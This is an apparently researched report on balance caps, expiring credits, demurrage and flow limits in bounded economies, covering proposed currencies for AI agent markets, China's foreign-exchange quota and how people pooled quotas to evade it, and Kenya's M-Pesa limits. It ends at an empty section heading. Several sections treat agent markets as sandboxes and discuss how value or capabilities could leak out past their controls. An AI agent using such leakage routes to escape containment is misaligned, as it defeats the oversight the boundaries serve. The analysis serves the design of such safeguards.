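# Balance caps, expiring credits and demurrage as ways to keep a closed economy small

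## What are balance caps, expiring credits and demurrage, and what is a bounded economy?

Balance caps, expiring credits and demurrage limit how much value people can build up in a particular kind of money. A balance cap sets a maximum holding. An expiring credit becomes worthless after a certain date. Demurrage is a regular charge on holding money, so a balance shrinks over time. Central banks, small towns, shops and game companies have used or planned at least one of these rules, usually for a money that circulates alongside the ordinary currency.

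Money of this kind often belongs to a bounded economy, a system of exchange with few and controlled links to the outside, whose units people are supposed to spend only inside it. A works canteen with its own payment card is a small example. An employee loads €50 onto the card at a machine and pays for lunch with it, but no shop in town will take the card. The machine is a gateway, a permitted point where people can exchange inside units for outside money or goods, or the reverse. If the employer refunds unused credit when somebody leaves the firm, the refund desk is a second gateway. If an employee with too much credit buys lunch for a colleague and takes cash for it, the credit has become cash without passing through either gateway. This is an example of leakage, which is value or activity leaving a bounded economy by routes its designers did not intend.

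In much larger systems, too, currency can leak out even when there is no official way to exchange it. The European Central Bank (ECB), in *Virtual Currency Schemes* (2012), sorted private digital currencies by whether users can buy them with ordinary money and sell them back. In a closed scheme, users earn the currency inside and, at least in theory, cannot trade it outside. In a one-way scheme, they can buy the currency but cannot sell it back. In a two-way scheme, such as the Linden Dollar of the virtual world Second Life, they can do both. The ECB's example of a closed scheme was the gold that players earn in the online game World of Warcraft. The game's developer, Blizzard Entertainment, forbids players to buy or sell this gold for real money and can suspend or ban those who do, yet the ECB noted signs of a black market.

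### Markets for AI agents

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Researchers have begun to build markets in which these agents trade in a currency of their own. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) put 25 agents, drawn from five different models, into a market for office and programming work and gave them all the same starting balance. In each round, every agent receives tasks from its principal (the person or organisation it stands for) and has to hire another agent to do them. The others submit sealed bids, the winner does the work at its own expense, and the buyer then pays between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and copies the richest.

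Value enters this market as rewards for finished tasks and leaves it as computing costs. Liu and colleagues found that the surplus per completed task was 1.58 times as high when agents traded in the market as when each agent did its own tasks. Any restriction on the currency that stopped agents from paying for useful work would reduce that surplus.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 agents answered arithmetic questions over 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units, earned 100 for every answer, was fined 500 for a wrong one, and paid 1 unit for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) it wrote. The token charge is a sink, which is a fee, tax or purchase that permanently removes currency from a closed system. An agent that needed 300 tokens for each correct answer would lose 200 units a round and go bankrupt in the sixth. This charge was not demurrage, because agents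 paid it for writing tokens rather than for holding money.

*BazaarBench* (2026), a fairly elaborate simulation, has 100 agents trade second-hand goods for their users over 30 simulated days. The items come from a public eBay sample and are priced from $1 to $5,000. The boundary in experiments like this needs little enforcement because the money is simulated and no outside seller accepts it, but an agent market that does real work for real customers lacks that protection.

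*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written by a group based mostly at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest account of what the boundary of a real agent market might look like. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another, and describes such economies along two dimensions. The first is origin, meaning whether somebody builds the economy intentionally, e.g. for safe experiments, or it arises spontaneously as more people put agents to work. The second is permeability, meaning how much events inside the economy affect the outside, and vice versa.

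The two dimensions are independent, but Tomašev and colleagues expect a spontaneous and highly permeable economy unless someone intervenes. At the extreme, AI agents would take part in the existing human economy, and there would be no sandbox. Some people want this. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, own assets and act as peers of humans in a "global, permissionless market".

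The argument for a boundary is largely that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for a person to check each one. Tomašev and colleagues point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices, and warn that a crash in a permeable agent economy could similarly spread to everyone outside it. They add that permeability depends on the choices of many people and companies, so no single one of them controls it. The operator of one marketplace can close its own gateways, but it cannot stop its customers from making arrangements elsewhere.

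Tomašev and colleagues suggest, among other things, giving agents a separate currency. If agents pay each other in ordinary money, a failure among them reaches bank accounts directly. With a separate currency, the first losses fall on balances in that currency, and trouble can spread further only through an exchange, which people can watch, slow down or close. They claim only partial insulation, and write that a fully impermeable sandbox "would be useless". Agents would still have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, and the currency might be convertible into computing time or a budget for actions in the real world.

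*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written a few months later by much the same group, calls this difficulty "the leakage problem": an agent market is valuable only because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets it do so could also let dangerous capabilities out. This worry is broader than money leaving the market, because code or information can get out without anybody paying for it, and a limit on balances would not directly prevent that.

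Neither paper proposes a balance cap on agents' money or a demurrage charge, so applying these tools to agents goes beyond the framework. But both papers discuss related measures. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions credits that an issuer releases and periodically refreshes. It also adopts advice from the literature on community currencies to keep money circulating to avoid hoarding, and to set a low limit on any exchange with outside money. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any agent or group of agents from amassing an outsized share of power and computing resources, using taxes if necessary.

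### The tools

The table compares the four limits on holdings with the flow limit, which restricts the movement of units instead. The last column shows how each would affect a hypothetical person who receives 100 units a month and never spends any.

| Tool | Rule | Example | What the hoarder can accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance cap (central banks call it a holding limit) | A limit on how much one holder may hold at any moment | A travel card that holds at most 500 units | 500 |
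| Aggregate cap | A limit on the total number of units in existence, whoever holds them | An arcade that makes 10,000 tokens and no more | Up to all 10,000 |
| Expiry | A unit becomes worthless after a set date or period | Canteen credit that lapses after 12 months | 1,200 |
| Demurrage | A regular charge on holding money | A charge of 1% of the balance each month | Just under 10,000, after a very long time |
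| Flow limit | A limit on how much a holder may move per payment or per period | A wallet that pays out at most 50 units a day | No maximum |

A demurrage charge of 1% a month takes more from a large balance than from a small one, so a hoard grows until the charge equals the income. With an income of 100 units a month, the hoard would reach about 7,000 units after ten years and eventually level off at 10,000. The 1% rate is realistic. Holders of stamp scrip, the paper form of this money in the 1930s, typically had to buy a stamp each month for 1% of a note's face value to keep the note valid. To hold the hoarder to 1,200 units, as the twelve-month expiry does, the charge would have to be more than 8% a month. Demurrage at the usual rates is therefore a fairly weak limit on size.

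With each tool, designers must also consider where the excess goes. When a payment would push a balance over its cap, the system can refuse the payment or perform a sweep, which automatically transfers anything above the cap to a linked outside account. Sweeps are convenient for users, but they are also a gateway through which money leaves the economy whenever a balance would exceed the cap. Holders can also turn to a substitute store of value, meaning anything uncapped or undecaying that they keep instead of the limited money. For example, if canteen credit expires in December, some employees will stock up on chocolate in November.

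Britain recently faced the choice between a balance cap and an aggregate cap for stablecoins, which are privately issued digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against an ordinary currency. In November 2025 the Bank of England proposed capping holdings of any one large sterling stablecoin at £20,000 per person and £10 million per business. Payment Expert's *Bank of England scraps stablecoin holding limits* (2026) reports that the Bank replaced both caps with a £40 billion limit on issuance the following June, after objections from industry and the House of Lords. According to The Paypers' *Bank of England publishes stablecoin rules for systemic issuers*, the Bank reasoned that a limit on each coin's total issue achieves the same policy outcome, costs less, is simpler to run and does not restrict individual households or firms.

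That reasoning suits the Bank's purpose because the Bank is concerned with the total. Two million people would hold £40 billion if each held the old personal maximum, but for the supply of credit it arguably matters little whether two million people hold that sum or two thousand. An aggregate cap on its own would be the wrong tool for preventing a single agent from becoming very rich.

The European Union has so far kept to individual limits for the digital euro, a planned electronic form of central bank money. Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation* describes a draft law that the committee approved in June 2026 by 43 votes to 14. Under the draft, the European Commission would set a maximum holding per person on the ECB's recommendation and review it at least every two years. Companies could not keep digital euros for more than 24 hours, which limits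 time instead of amount. The law was still under negotiation on 11 November, according to Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026).

### Why people have imposed such limits

Most of those who adopted these rules had goals other than stopping leakage. Regulators cap prepaid and mobile wallets largely to make them less useful for money laundering, a risk the ECB also saw in the unregulated virtual currencies of 2012. The British and European limits on new digital money are meant to protect bank deposits, because banks that lose deposits may lend less. The towns that issued stamp scrip during the Depression wanted to raise velocity, the number of times people spend an average unit of money in a period. A shop whose gift cards expire may simply want breakage, the prepaid value that customers never redeem and the issuer keeps. Game companies use caps and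 sinks to limit inflation, because players add to the money supply whenever they earn gold by killing monsters.

A few bounded economies were designed to prevent escape. In the Second World War, captors who followed the Geneva rules could pay working prisoners in camp scrip, because ordinary money might help the prisoners get away. American coal companies had a less respectable motive for paying miners in scrip that only the company store accepted. Miners who could change it into dollars at all had to pay a fee, and because they were more or less captive customers, the store could charge high prices. Both systems relied mainly on a separate currency with controlled exchange into ordinary money, much as in the proposal for an agent currency, rather than on a limit on how much anyone could hold.

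The records of caps, expiry and demurrage are therefore only indirect evidence about leakage. Even the direction of the flow can differ. A holding limit on the digital euro is meant to stop outside money from rushing in, whereas the operator of an agent market would worry about value getting out. The records can show whether people complied, where they put the excess and what they could no longer do with their money. The two questions that matter for any closed economy are whether a smaller stock of value leaks less and what users lose when somebody keeps it small. Answering them from these records takes some inference.

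## Why might a smaller stock of value leak less, and should the limit fall on balances or on transfers?

Small balances may leak less because turning game gold or canteen credit into cash takes much the same effort whatever the amount. The holder has to find a buyer, arrange a way to receive the money and risk losing the account, so people with little to move may not bother.

### The exit threshold

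Suppose that moving credits out of the economy has a fixed cost, F, and that the person moving them gains a net share, g, of the amount moved. This share is the extra value a credit has outside, minus any costs that rise with the amount, such as a dealer's commission. Moving an amount M then gains the person gM before the fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only if gM exceeds F, that is, if M exceeds F/g.

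If an exit costs a fixed 500 credits (F) and gains the holder 5% of the balance moved (g), it breaks even at 10,000 credits. A holder with 15,000 would gain 750, or 250 after the cost. Under a balance cap of 2,000, a single exit could gain at most 100 credits, so the holder would lose at least 400.

A cap deters people only if leaving has a fixed cost, because if every cost rises in proportion to the sum, F is zero and so is the threshold. Penalties can be proportional or fixed. A fine set as a percentage of the money moved lowers g and takes the same share of large and small sums, whereas closing the offender's account is closer to a fixed cost. The threshold can also fall over time. If somebody writes a program that handles the whole exit and F drops to 50, leaving is profitable for anyone with more than 1,000 credits, and a cap of 2,000 is too high.

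### Pooling, refilling and extra accounts

Capped holders can pool their credits. Six people with 2,000 credits each have 12,000 together, which brings a gain of 600 for a single payment of 500. Their profit is only 100, or about 17 each, so a little friction would be enough to stop them. Each member adds 100 to the pool's gain. If recruiting and paying each member costs 20 credits, the pool needs seven people to make a profit, and if it costs 100 or more, no pool can. Lowering the cap to 200 would cut each member's contribution to the gain to 10 credits, so even a small cost per member would leave little or no profit.

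One person with six accounts faces none of this friction. A cap on each account limits people only if the operator knows who is behind every account, and the easier it is to open another account, the less the cap restricts people. Operators of agent markets are especially vulnerable to this because a customer can run many copies of the same agent.

A holder can also leave repeatedly. Someone who accumulates 2,000 credits every month and moves them all out transfers 24,000 in a year and gains 1,200 before paying F. If they had to pay F each time, they would lose 400 a month and soon stop. But many of the costs of leaving, such as finding a reliable buyer or opening an outside account, arise only once. If F is paid only once, the holder is ahead from the sixth month and makes 700 in the first year. Whether this pays depends on the holder's income and hardly at all on the balance cap.

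Finally, a broker can turn the fixed cost into a percentage. Suppose the broker pays F once and charges customers 3% of what they move. Customers still gain 2% on any sum, even 50 credits, so they face no threshold. The broker recovers the fixed cost of 500 after handling about 16,700 credits, or nine full balances. In practice, a cap's effect on leakage may therefore depend less on how much one holder can gain than on whether there is enough business to support a broker.

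### What each limit lets a holder build up

The next table assumes a holder earns 500 credits a month and spends nothing. It compares the most they could accumulate under each rule with the threshold of 10,000, ignoring for now any loss from staying.

| Rule | Ceiling | Gain from moving it all, at 5% | Result after paying F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demurrage of 2% a month | 25,000 (500/0.02) | 1,250 | 750 ahead |
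| Expiry after 12 months | 6,000 | 300 | 200 behind |
| Balance cap of 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 400 behind |

Only demurrage allows a balance above the threshold. The holder would pass it in 26 months, compared with just over 20 without a charge. To keep the balance from ever passing 10,000, the operator would have to charge 5% a month.

Demurrage also gives people a new reason to leave. At 2% a month, a balance left untouched for a year loses 21.5% of its value. Somebody who expects to hold the money that long avoids this loss by leaving, on top of gaining the original 5%, so g rises to about 26.5% and the threshold falls from 10,000 credits to roughly 1,900. At the ceiling of 25,000 credits, the charge is 500 credits a month, equal to the whole cost of leaving. The effect is smaller for people who spend their credits quickly, and somebody who would otherwise hold the money for one month has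 a threshold of about 7,100.

Expiry has a stronger effect on credits that the holder cannot use in time. Those credits will soon be worth nothing inside the economy, so any outside price is better, and selling them outside becomes worthwhile at about 480 credits, less than one month's income in the example. A cap can have a similar effect if the system refuses payments into a full account. An earner who is about to lose 500 credits has good reason to ask the customer to pay in some other way, and then the value never enters the economy. Or the earner may take payment in a substitute store of value, as players of some online games have done with rare items.

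The limits reduce how much people can take out at one time, but they also make staying less attractive. A cap set well above what most people need would rarely discourage anyone from staying, but demurrage makes staying less attractive for everyone who holds money for long.

### Stocks and flows

A balance cap limits a stock, the amount of value inside the economy at a given moment, whereas leakage is a flow, an amount per month or year. In a steady state, the stock equals the inflow multiplied by the average time a unit stays (Little's law in queueing theory). With an inflow of 500 credits a month and an average stay of twelve months, the stock is 6,000 credits. If the average stay drops to four months, the stock falls to 2,000, but the same amount of value passes through each month.

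A similar identity for spending is MV = PY, where M is the stock of money, V its velocity, P the average price and Y the quantity of goods and services sold in the period. A small stock can therefore support a large economy if the money is spent often. If 1,000 agents hold an average of 100 credits each, the stock is 100,000 credits. If each credit is spent once a day, sales come to 36.5 million credits a year.

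This helps anyone who wants to cap balances without restricting trade, but it is less good for containment. If just 1% of those sales take value outside the economy, 365,000 credits' worth leaves in a year, more than three times the entire stock. The stock need not shrink, because a player who sells game gold for dollars hands the gold to another player, who can sell it again next week.

Graf von Luckner, Koepke and Sgherri (2024), in *Crypto as a Marketplace for Capital Flight*, make the same point about countries that restrict foreign currency. When one resident buys cryptocurrency from another to sell it abroad, the buyer moves savings out of the country, but the purchase doesn't change the country's total foreign assets. They compare it to buying the key to an overseas bank locker where someone else has already put money.

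A balance cap and a flow limit therefore limit different kinds of loss. With 1,000 holders and a cap of 2,000 credits each, a sudden exit can remove at most 2 million credits, whichever route people take, even if thieves broke into every account overnight. But the cap doesn't limit the total lost over time. If every holder refilled to the cap and emptied their account each month, 24 million credits would leave in a year.

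A flow limit at the gateway restricts withdrawals instead of balances. If each holder may take out 200 credits a month, at most 2.4 million can leave through the gateway in a year, however large the balances are. The limit also reduces the incentive to set up an exit. At a gain of 5%, a holder who moves 200 a month makes 10 and needs 50 months to recover a fixed cost of 500, while one who moves 2,000 a month needs only five. But the limit applies only at the gateway. People who find a way around it can take out everything they have accumulated, which may be a lot if there is no balance cap.

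An operator worried about sudden loss would cap balances, and one worried about a steady drain would limit transfers at the gateway. Using both would protect against more than either does alone. Both work without anyone watching, so they fit the call by Tomašev and colleagues for guardrails set up in advance. A flow limit on every payment inside the economy would be much less targeted, because it would also slow the circulation that lets a small stock support a lot of trade.

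Pooling and extra accounts weaken flow limits just as they weaken caps. Six people who may each take out 200 credits a month can together take out 1,200, and they recover the fixed cost in nine months instead of the 50 that one person would need. A rule China has applied to its own citizens for almost twenty years gives some idea of how much these methods can weaken a limit.

### China's foreign exchange quota

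Chinese citizens may each buy foreign currency worth up to $50,000 a year. The limit was $20,000, according to Caixin Global's *Five Things to Know about Personal Forex Purchases in China* (2017), until the State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE) raised it in February 2007. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada lists several needs, including study and medical treatment abroad, for which people can buy more if they show proof.

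The quota is a flow limit at a gateway, with no cap on how much yuan people may hold. Somebody with the equivalent of $10 million would need 200 years to take it all out under one quota, so the rich have a strong reason to use other people's quotas.

People quickly found ways around the quota. *Regulations or Restrictions* (He, 2022) describes a practice known in Chinese as "ants moving", in which a person with a large sum splits it among friends and relatives, who each send a part abroad. Sixth Tone's *Why China's Richest Worry About Moving Money Abroad* adds that strangers sometimes lent their quotas for a small fee. In the model, the cost of recruiting each member can stop a pool from forming, but here that cost was evidently low.

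SAFE told the public that some people were evading the quota by breaking large sums into small ones, and in 2009 it banned the practice in a circular that described what banks should look for. One warning sign was five or more people buying foreign currency and sending it to the same recipient abroad on the same day or successive days. Another was five or more direct relatives passing currency bought within their quotas to one person's account. A family of four could move $200,000 a year without reaching either threshold, although a final clause covered any other splitting done to avoid the limit. The circular also let people buy currency with money from a direct relative's account, so a bank could not treat family money as suspicious in itself.

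The cases SAFE later published look much like the arithmetic of pooling. In 2015 a man from Shanghai used the quotas of 21 people to move $1,049,600, which is $400 less than the most that 21 quotas allow. A man from Guangdong used 34 people's quotas to move $2.4 million between January 2016 and July 2017, which let him draw on two years' allowances. A branch of China Merchants Bank in Hangzhou acted as the broker itself, using the quotas of 303 people on behalf of its clients.

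The fines did little to make moving money abroad unprofitable. SAFE fined the men from Shanghai and Guangdong roughly 5% of what they had moved. Exante Data's *Anatomy of capital flight in China* puts the average fine at around 8%, based on 417 cases of all kinds that SAFE published, dating from October 2006 to March 2023. If SAFE caught one offender in ten, an 8% fine would have an expected cost of 0.8% of the money moved. By comparison, the yuan lost nearly 7% against the dollar in 2016 alone, according to China Economic Review's *Few people take advantage of forex reset* (2017). SAFE also put offenders on a watch list and reported them to the central bank's credit system, which probably worried people with modest sums more than the fine did.

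Graf von Luckner and colleagues model what happens when such quotas become tradable. Some residents who expect the currency to fall use up their own quotas, then buy cryptocurrency to get the rest of their savings out. Once they have bought what other residents will sell at the normal price, the local price rises above the world price. When the premium is high enough, people who never meant to send money abroad use their quotas to buy cryptocurrency there and sell it at home for a profit, so the market creates outflows that would not otherwise have happened. The model also applies to private deals for access to someone's quota, because the exchange mainly makes it easier to find a partner and agree on a price.

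Once people can trade unused quotas, the effective limit is the sum of everyone's quotas. China has about 1.4 billion people, so its quotas add up to about $70 trillion a year, several times the country's annual output. An operator with a thousand customers can easily add up their quotas in advance to find the most that can leave.

### How much escaped

Nobody seems to have measured how much money left China on borrowed quotas. Existing estimates cover either all routes together or some other route. Gunter (2017), in *Corruption, costs, and family*, puts total capital flight at $425 billion in 2014, give or take $60 billion. That would have filled the quotas of 8.5 million people, about 0.6% of the population, but much of it will have left by other means. Companies, for instance, can overstate the price of imports and leave the difference abroad.

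The best-documented way for households to move money out of China was through bank cards. Wong (2017), in *China's Current Account*, noticed that official figures for Chinese travellers' spending had grown implausibly fast, to $292 billion in 2015. She estimated normal spending in several ways, e.g. from the number of travellers and from destination countries' earnings from visitors. The excess was 1% to 1.4% of China's GDP that year. The excess grew when the economy slowed and when people expected the yuan to fall, as one would expect of investment but not of holiday spending.

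Travellers could use their cards to take out more than $50,000 a year because nobody enforced the quota on cards until the outflows made the news. A limit per payment also achieves very little without a limit per period. Some travellers bought investment-type insurance in Hong Kong, and because the $5,000 limit applied to each card payment but not to the number of payments, they reportedly swiped the same card again and again.

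The yearly limit of 100,000 yuan (about $15,300) on cash withdrawals abroad used to apply to each card, so someone with five cards had five allowances. Xinhua's *China toughens rules on overseas cash withdrawals* (2017) reported that at the end of 2017 SAFE changed the limit to 100,000 yuan per person across all cards. SAFE's rule includes supplementary cards, and people who exceed the limit can't withdraw cash abroad for the rest of that year or the whole of the next. The penalty is the same however far they exceed the limit, so it adds to the fixed cost of leaving.

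### What enforcement changed

The authorities began to apply the main quota more strictly in 2016 and 2017 but left it at $50,000. An official at one Shanghai bank told Fortune (2016) that the bank had stopped customers from transferring foreign currency to relatives. From January 2017, buyers of foreign currency had to state on a form what the money was for, and buying property or securities abroad was not an accepted purpose. From the middle of that year, banks had to check the declarations.

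Wang's *Negative Capital Shock, Overseas Buyers, and Housing Market* (2024) tested the effect on American housing. Using deed records from 2014 to 2021, she identified buyers with Chinese, Indian and Russian names and took cash purchases as a sign that the buyer lived abroad. Before 2017, Chinese buyers made far more cash purchases than the other two groups. Afterwards the gap narrowed by over 30%, while Chinese purchases with a mortgage stayed fairly steady until the pandemic. Names and cash are rough markers of foreign buyers, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a drop only among Chinese cash buyers and only after the rules changed.

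The result suggests that a flow limit can work when banks check who is sending the money and why. It does not show that less money left China overall, because Wang studied only one use of the money in one country. Exante Data's cases suggest that some of the money moved to other channels. The use of other people's quotas rose between 2015 and 2017 and then declined, and from 2018 most cases involved underground banks, which are illegal money dealers. These are only the cases that SAFE caught and chose to publish, typically almost three years later, so a change in what the police were looking for could explain part of the shift.

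Cryptocurrency offered another way round. Using the public record of Bitcoin transactions, Hu, Lee and Putniņš (2020) found in *Capital Flight* that purchases at Chinese exchanges followed by sales at foreign ones made up almost a third of Chinese Bitcoin volume. China has since banned trading in cryptocurrency, but International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026), citing the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, reports large transfers between personal wallets. Some of that $104 billion may be ordinary payments, since people also use cryptocurrency to send money home or buy goods.

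People also still use other people's quotas. Sinoblawg's *China is Tightening Foreign Exchange Control from 1 January 2026* calls it an open secret that one sender could control many people's bank accounts and send up to $50,000 a year from each. The law blog expects banks to respond to the new rules by using face scans for transfers as small as 5,000 yuan, about a seventieth of the yearly quota.

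## How do balance limits on e-money and mobile money work, and why do they keep rising?

China's foreign exchange quota seems to have worked better once banks had to check who was sending money and why. Regulators of e-money, prepaid value that a company stores electronically for its customers, tie limits to a similar check. Under these tiered limits, the less a provider knows about a customer, the less money that customer may hold and move.

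### How the tiers work

When somebody opens an account, the provider records which details it has verified and puts the account in a tier. The tier sets the balance cap and usually a limit per payment and per day. Customers who want a higher limit have to verify more details, for example by showing an identity document.

Nigeria's central bank introduced three account tiers in 2013. People without identity documents could open an account in the lowest tier and hold up to 200,000 naira. The middle tier allowed 400,000, and the top tier, for customers who passed the full checks, had no cap. The central bank later raised the two caps to 300,000 and 500,000 naira.

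India caps the balances of even fully identified customers. In 2021 the Reserve Bank of India doubled the cap on their prepaid wallets from 100,000 to 200,000 rupees, while wallets opened with minimal details stayed at 10,000. It made the same increase for payments banks, which take deposits and handle payments but may not lend. With the customer's consent, a payments bank can move anything above the cap into an account at a partner bank. Because the cap applies at the end of the day, a customer with 190,000 rupees can receive another 30,000, and the payments bank moves 20,000 to the partner that evening. The cap therefore limits only how much of the customer's money the payments bank holds. The planners of the digital euro have a similar link to bank accounts in mind.

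The European Union has lowered its limit for anonymous customers. A 2015 directive let member states waive identity checks on some prepaid cards holding up to €250. After terrorists who had used prepaid cards attacked Paris that year, a 2018 directive cut the limit to €150 and required checks for online payments above €50. Those figures apply until a new regulation replaces them in July 2027.

In February 2025 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, changed its wording to ask for measures "proportionate" to the risk. It wants countries to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. If strict rules shut out people without papers, they will keep using cash, which is harder to trace. A low cap lets them open accounts while limiting what a criminal can do with one account. Moving €15,000 on anonymous €150 cards, for example,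 would take 100 cards.

Kenya also has a lighter tier for small issuers. Under the payment regulations of the Central Bank of Kenya (2014), a company can register as a small issuer if only firms in its own corporate group accept its e-money. It may not owe more than 100 million shillings across all its customers or allow single payments above 20,000 shillings. In return, the central bank can exempt it from most of the other rules, including the duty to keep a register of its customers' identities.

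### M-Pesa's rising ceiling

Kenya's largest mobile money service, M-Pesa, had to follow the full rules. The phone company Safaricom launched it in March 2007, mainly so that people working in cities could send money home. Customers hand cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits their phone account. They can send the credit to another phone or exchange it for cash at any agent. By January 2010 there were 16,900 of these shops (Mas and Radcliffe, *Mobile Payments go Viral*, 2010). With so many places to exchange cash and credit, M-Pesa is hardly a closed economy, but its history shows what can happen to a cap as people find more uses for a currency.

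| Date | Maximum balance (shillings) | Maximum per payment | Maximum per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2010 | 50,000 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| By 2017 | 100,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| 17 March 2020 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 15 August 2023 | 500,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| 21 September 2023 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

GSMA's *Kenya's new regulatory framework for e-money issuers* explains that the central bank set its requirements in letters to each provider until 2014, which is probably why the early limits are hard to trace. The 2014 regulations contain no balance cap for ordinary issuers, but they limit single payments to 70,000 shillings and the amount loaded in a month to 1 million, and let the central bank change both figures.

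The payment limits in the first row come from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study produced with the central bank, and the balance cap comes from Mbiti and Weil's *Mobile Banking* (2011). The limit per payment had reached 70,000 shillings by early 2012, when Newman listed Safaricom's new fees on the microfinance news site MicroCapital.

Sources give three figures for the balance cap just before the pandemic. Tech-ish's *2020 COVID reshapes mobile money · M-PESA Africa born · Business tools debut* (2026) puts it at 140,000 shillings, and Central Bank of Kenya's *Increase in Mobile Money Transaction and Wallet Limits*, a press release from September 2023, puts it at 150,000. But TechMoran in 2017 and Nation's *Safaricom wants Sh140,000 daily M-Pesa limit increased* in 2018 both reported a maximum balance of 100,000 and a daily limit of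 140,000. Because these two reports were written at the time and distinguish between the limits, 100,000 is the most likely figure, unless the cap rose in 2019. Later writers may have confused the balance cap with the daily limit. If the cap was 100,000, the central bank tripled it in March 2020, although Safaricom has since called the increase a doubling.

The press release also dates both 2023 increases to 15 August. However, Safaricom (2023) announced on 14 August that its limit per payment would stay at 150,000 shillings, and Capital Business' *Safaricom increases M-Pesa's each transaction limit to Sh250,000 after CBK nod* (2023) reports that customers got the higher limit on 21 September.

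The limits were the same in 2025, except that M-Pesa users could now send up to 500,000 shillings to a bank account in one payment through PesaLink, a network run by the bankers' association (TechCabal, *M-PESA users can now send up to $3,850 to banks with PesaLink*). The limit per payment probably still stood in August 2026, when the central bank began to accept phone payments for government securities, but only up to 250,000 shillings (Kamau 2026, *Investors Can Now Pay Government Securities Bids via M-Pesa*).

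The balance cap has grown tenfold in shillings since 2010 but only about sixfold in dollars, from roughly $650 to $3,850. Part of the increase made up for the shilling's loss of value. A cap set at a fixed amount of money gets tighter every year that prices rise.

### Who pressed for higher limits

At first the cap affected very few people. A 2008 survey found that fewer than 1% of accounts held over 1,000 shillings, a fiftieth of the cap, and a government audit the next year put the average balance at $2.70. These small balances were enough to support a large volume of transfers because the money moved on quickly. Mas and Radcliffe report that by January 2010 customers were sending each other $320 million a month, which over a year would equal about a tenth of Kenya's GDP.

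A few people already found the cap too low. In a 2009 survey that Mbiti and Weil analysed, half of M-Pesa users said they would like to receive their main income through M-Pesa. Of those who would not, 14% said their salary would not fit within the cap. From 2010 people could also open M-Kesho, a savings account at Equity Bank linked to M-Pesa, which had no maximum balance. Moving money into it was free, and moving it back cost 30 shillings. M-Kesho worked much like a sweep, except that customers had to move the money themselves.

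The central bank mainly feared money laundering. It also worried that people were using M-Pesa for savings, and according to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, the central bank ordered an analysis of how much money stayed in accounts and for how long. Commercial banks complained that Safaricom was doing banking business without a licence.

The pressure for higher limits came mostly from people who wanted to make or receive larger payments. TechMoran reported that sellers had complained about the limit per payment, especially for air tickets. In 2017 the Treasury began selling a bond, M-Akiba, only by phone, and the daily limit meant nobody could buy more than 140,000 shillings' worth a day. The minister in charge asked the central bank to raise the limit.

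In 2018, Safaricom asked for the daily limit to be doubled, pointing out that banks could send up to 999,999 shillings through PesaLink. The central bank was reluctant because it worried about money laundering and terrorist financing, according to Nation. The head of Telkom Kenya, a smaller rival, called the existing limit adequate.

Covid-19 ended the stalemate. On 16 March 2020 the central bank raised the limits, abolished the monthly limit and made small transfers free so that people would handle fewer banknotes. Itimu (2020), in *Central Bank of Kenya Allows Safaricom to Double MPESA Transaction Limits*, remarked that it had taken a pandemic for Safaricom to get what it wanted. The Star (2020) quoted the central bank as also expecting people to use less cash over the medium term, which suggests that the virus was not its only concern.

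The emergency measures were supposed to end on 30 June. Instead, the central bank extended the free transfers to the end of the year and decided that the new limits would remain in force, as Kenyans.co.ke reported in *CBK Extends Free Mobile Money Transactions* (2020). It had withdrawn the other measures by early 2023 but never lowered the limits. That August it raised them again after several providers applied for an increase. Lowering a cap is harder than raising it because, after an increase, some people have balances above the old limit and businesses are used to larger payments.

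### What the growth figures show

The central bank defended the higher limits with figures for March 2020 to June 2023. They cover payments to businesses through pay bill numbers, which customers use mainly for bills such as school fees and electricity, and till numbers, which they use to pay in shops. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Type of payment | Change in number of payments | Change in total value | Change in average payment |
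|---|---|---|---|
| Pay bill | +301% | +352% | +13% |
| Till | +433% | +166% | −50% |

The central bank said that the higher limits drove this growth "in part", but it is impossible to tell how much they contributed. Most of the growth came from people making many more payments of ordinary size, rather than the larger payments that a higher limit per payment allows. The average till payment halved, and the average bill payment grew by only 13% over more than three years of inflation. The higher balance cap could still have contributed, since many small payments can also bring a shop's account up to the cap.

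People had other reasons to pay by phone, since they wanted to avoid cash during the pandemic and transfers between phone accounts and banks were free until January 2023. Central Bank of Kenya's *Reintroduction of Charges for Mobile Money Wallet and Bank Account Transactions* reports that the value of those transfers rose from 157 billion to 800 billion shillings a month between March 2020 and October 2022, while the number of active mobile money users grew by over 6.2 million. All providers got the higher limits at the same time, so no group stayed under the old ones for comparison. In the first few months, payments involving businesses even fell slightly, according to Kachwanya's *Central Bank of Kenya reviews its emergency measures* (2020).

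The most direct evidence concerns payments that the old limit would have blocked. Business Today reported that between 20 April and 10 May 2020, Kenyans made an average of 5,457 payments a day of between 70,001 and 150,000 shillings, worth 564 million shillings a day. In March, they had made over 5 million person-to-person transfers a day, worth about 7.5 billion shillings. The newly permitted payments equalled only about 0.1% of those transfers by number, but about 7.5% by value. Not all of this was new business, since some of the payments must have replaced two smaller ones or a bank transfer.

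None of these figures measures account balances. A count of the accounts close to 300,000 shillings before the cap rose to 500,000 would be the obvious test, but the central bank did not include one in its announcement.

### Extra accounts and split payments

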